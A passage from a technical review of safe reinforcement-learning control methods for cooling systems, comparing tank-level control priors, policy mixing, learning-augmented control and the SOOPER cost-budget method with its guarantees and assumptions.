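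A tank is much easier to handle than a server hall, however. Its level is the previous level plus the water pumped in minus the water used. Given the amount of water used, the software can calculate exactly how full the tank would have been under the control prior, and the method relies on this calculation. In a server hall, the software would have to calculate the temperature of every rack under commands that the plant never received, which would require an accurate thermal model.

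The same paper proves that mixing a learned policy and a control prior in fixed proportions can't guarantee that the constraint is met if the learned policy may be arbitrarily bad. Even if the policy's share is small, an extreme enough command from it will violate the constraint.

*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) extends the related work on untrusted forecasts with a controller for nonlinear systems that adjusts how much it relies on a forecast as the true errors become known. The controller's guarantee covers total cost over the whole period, so it wouldn't replace a limit at every step. The paper tests the controller numerically.

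*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that uses an existing cautious policy to keep each episode within a fixed cost budget. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of what the rest of the episode would cost if the cautious policy took over after that action. With a budget of 20 and a cost so far of 12, the learned policy may act if the estimate is 7, but the cautious policy takes over if the estimate is 9, because the total would be 21.

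For cooling, a fixed budget has the advantage that it doesn't grow when the rules perform badly. SOOPER also learns a model of the system as it runs, so its estimates become less pessimistic with experience. Wendl and colleagues tested it in simulation and on physical hardware. But its guarantee is weaker, because it limits only the expected cost of each episode, and only with high probability. The guarantee also assumes known Lipschitz constants and a cautious policy that stays within the budget under every plausible model of the system. An operator would have to show that the existing cooling rules meet the requirement for the cautious policy.
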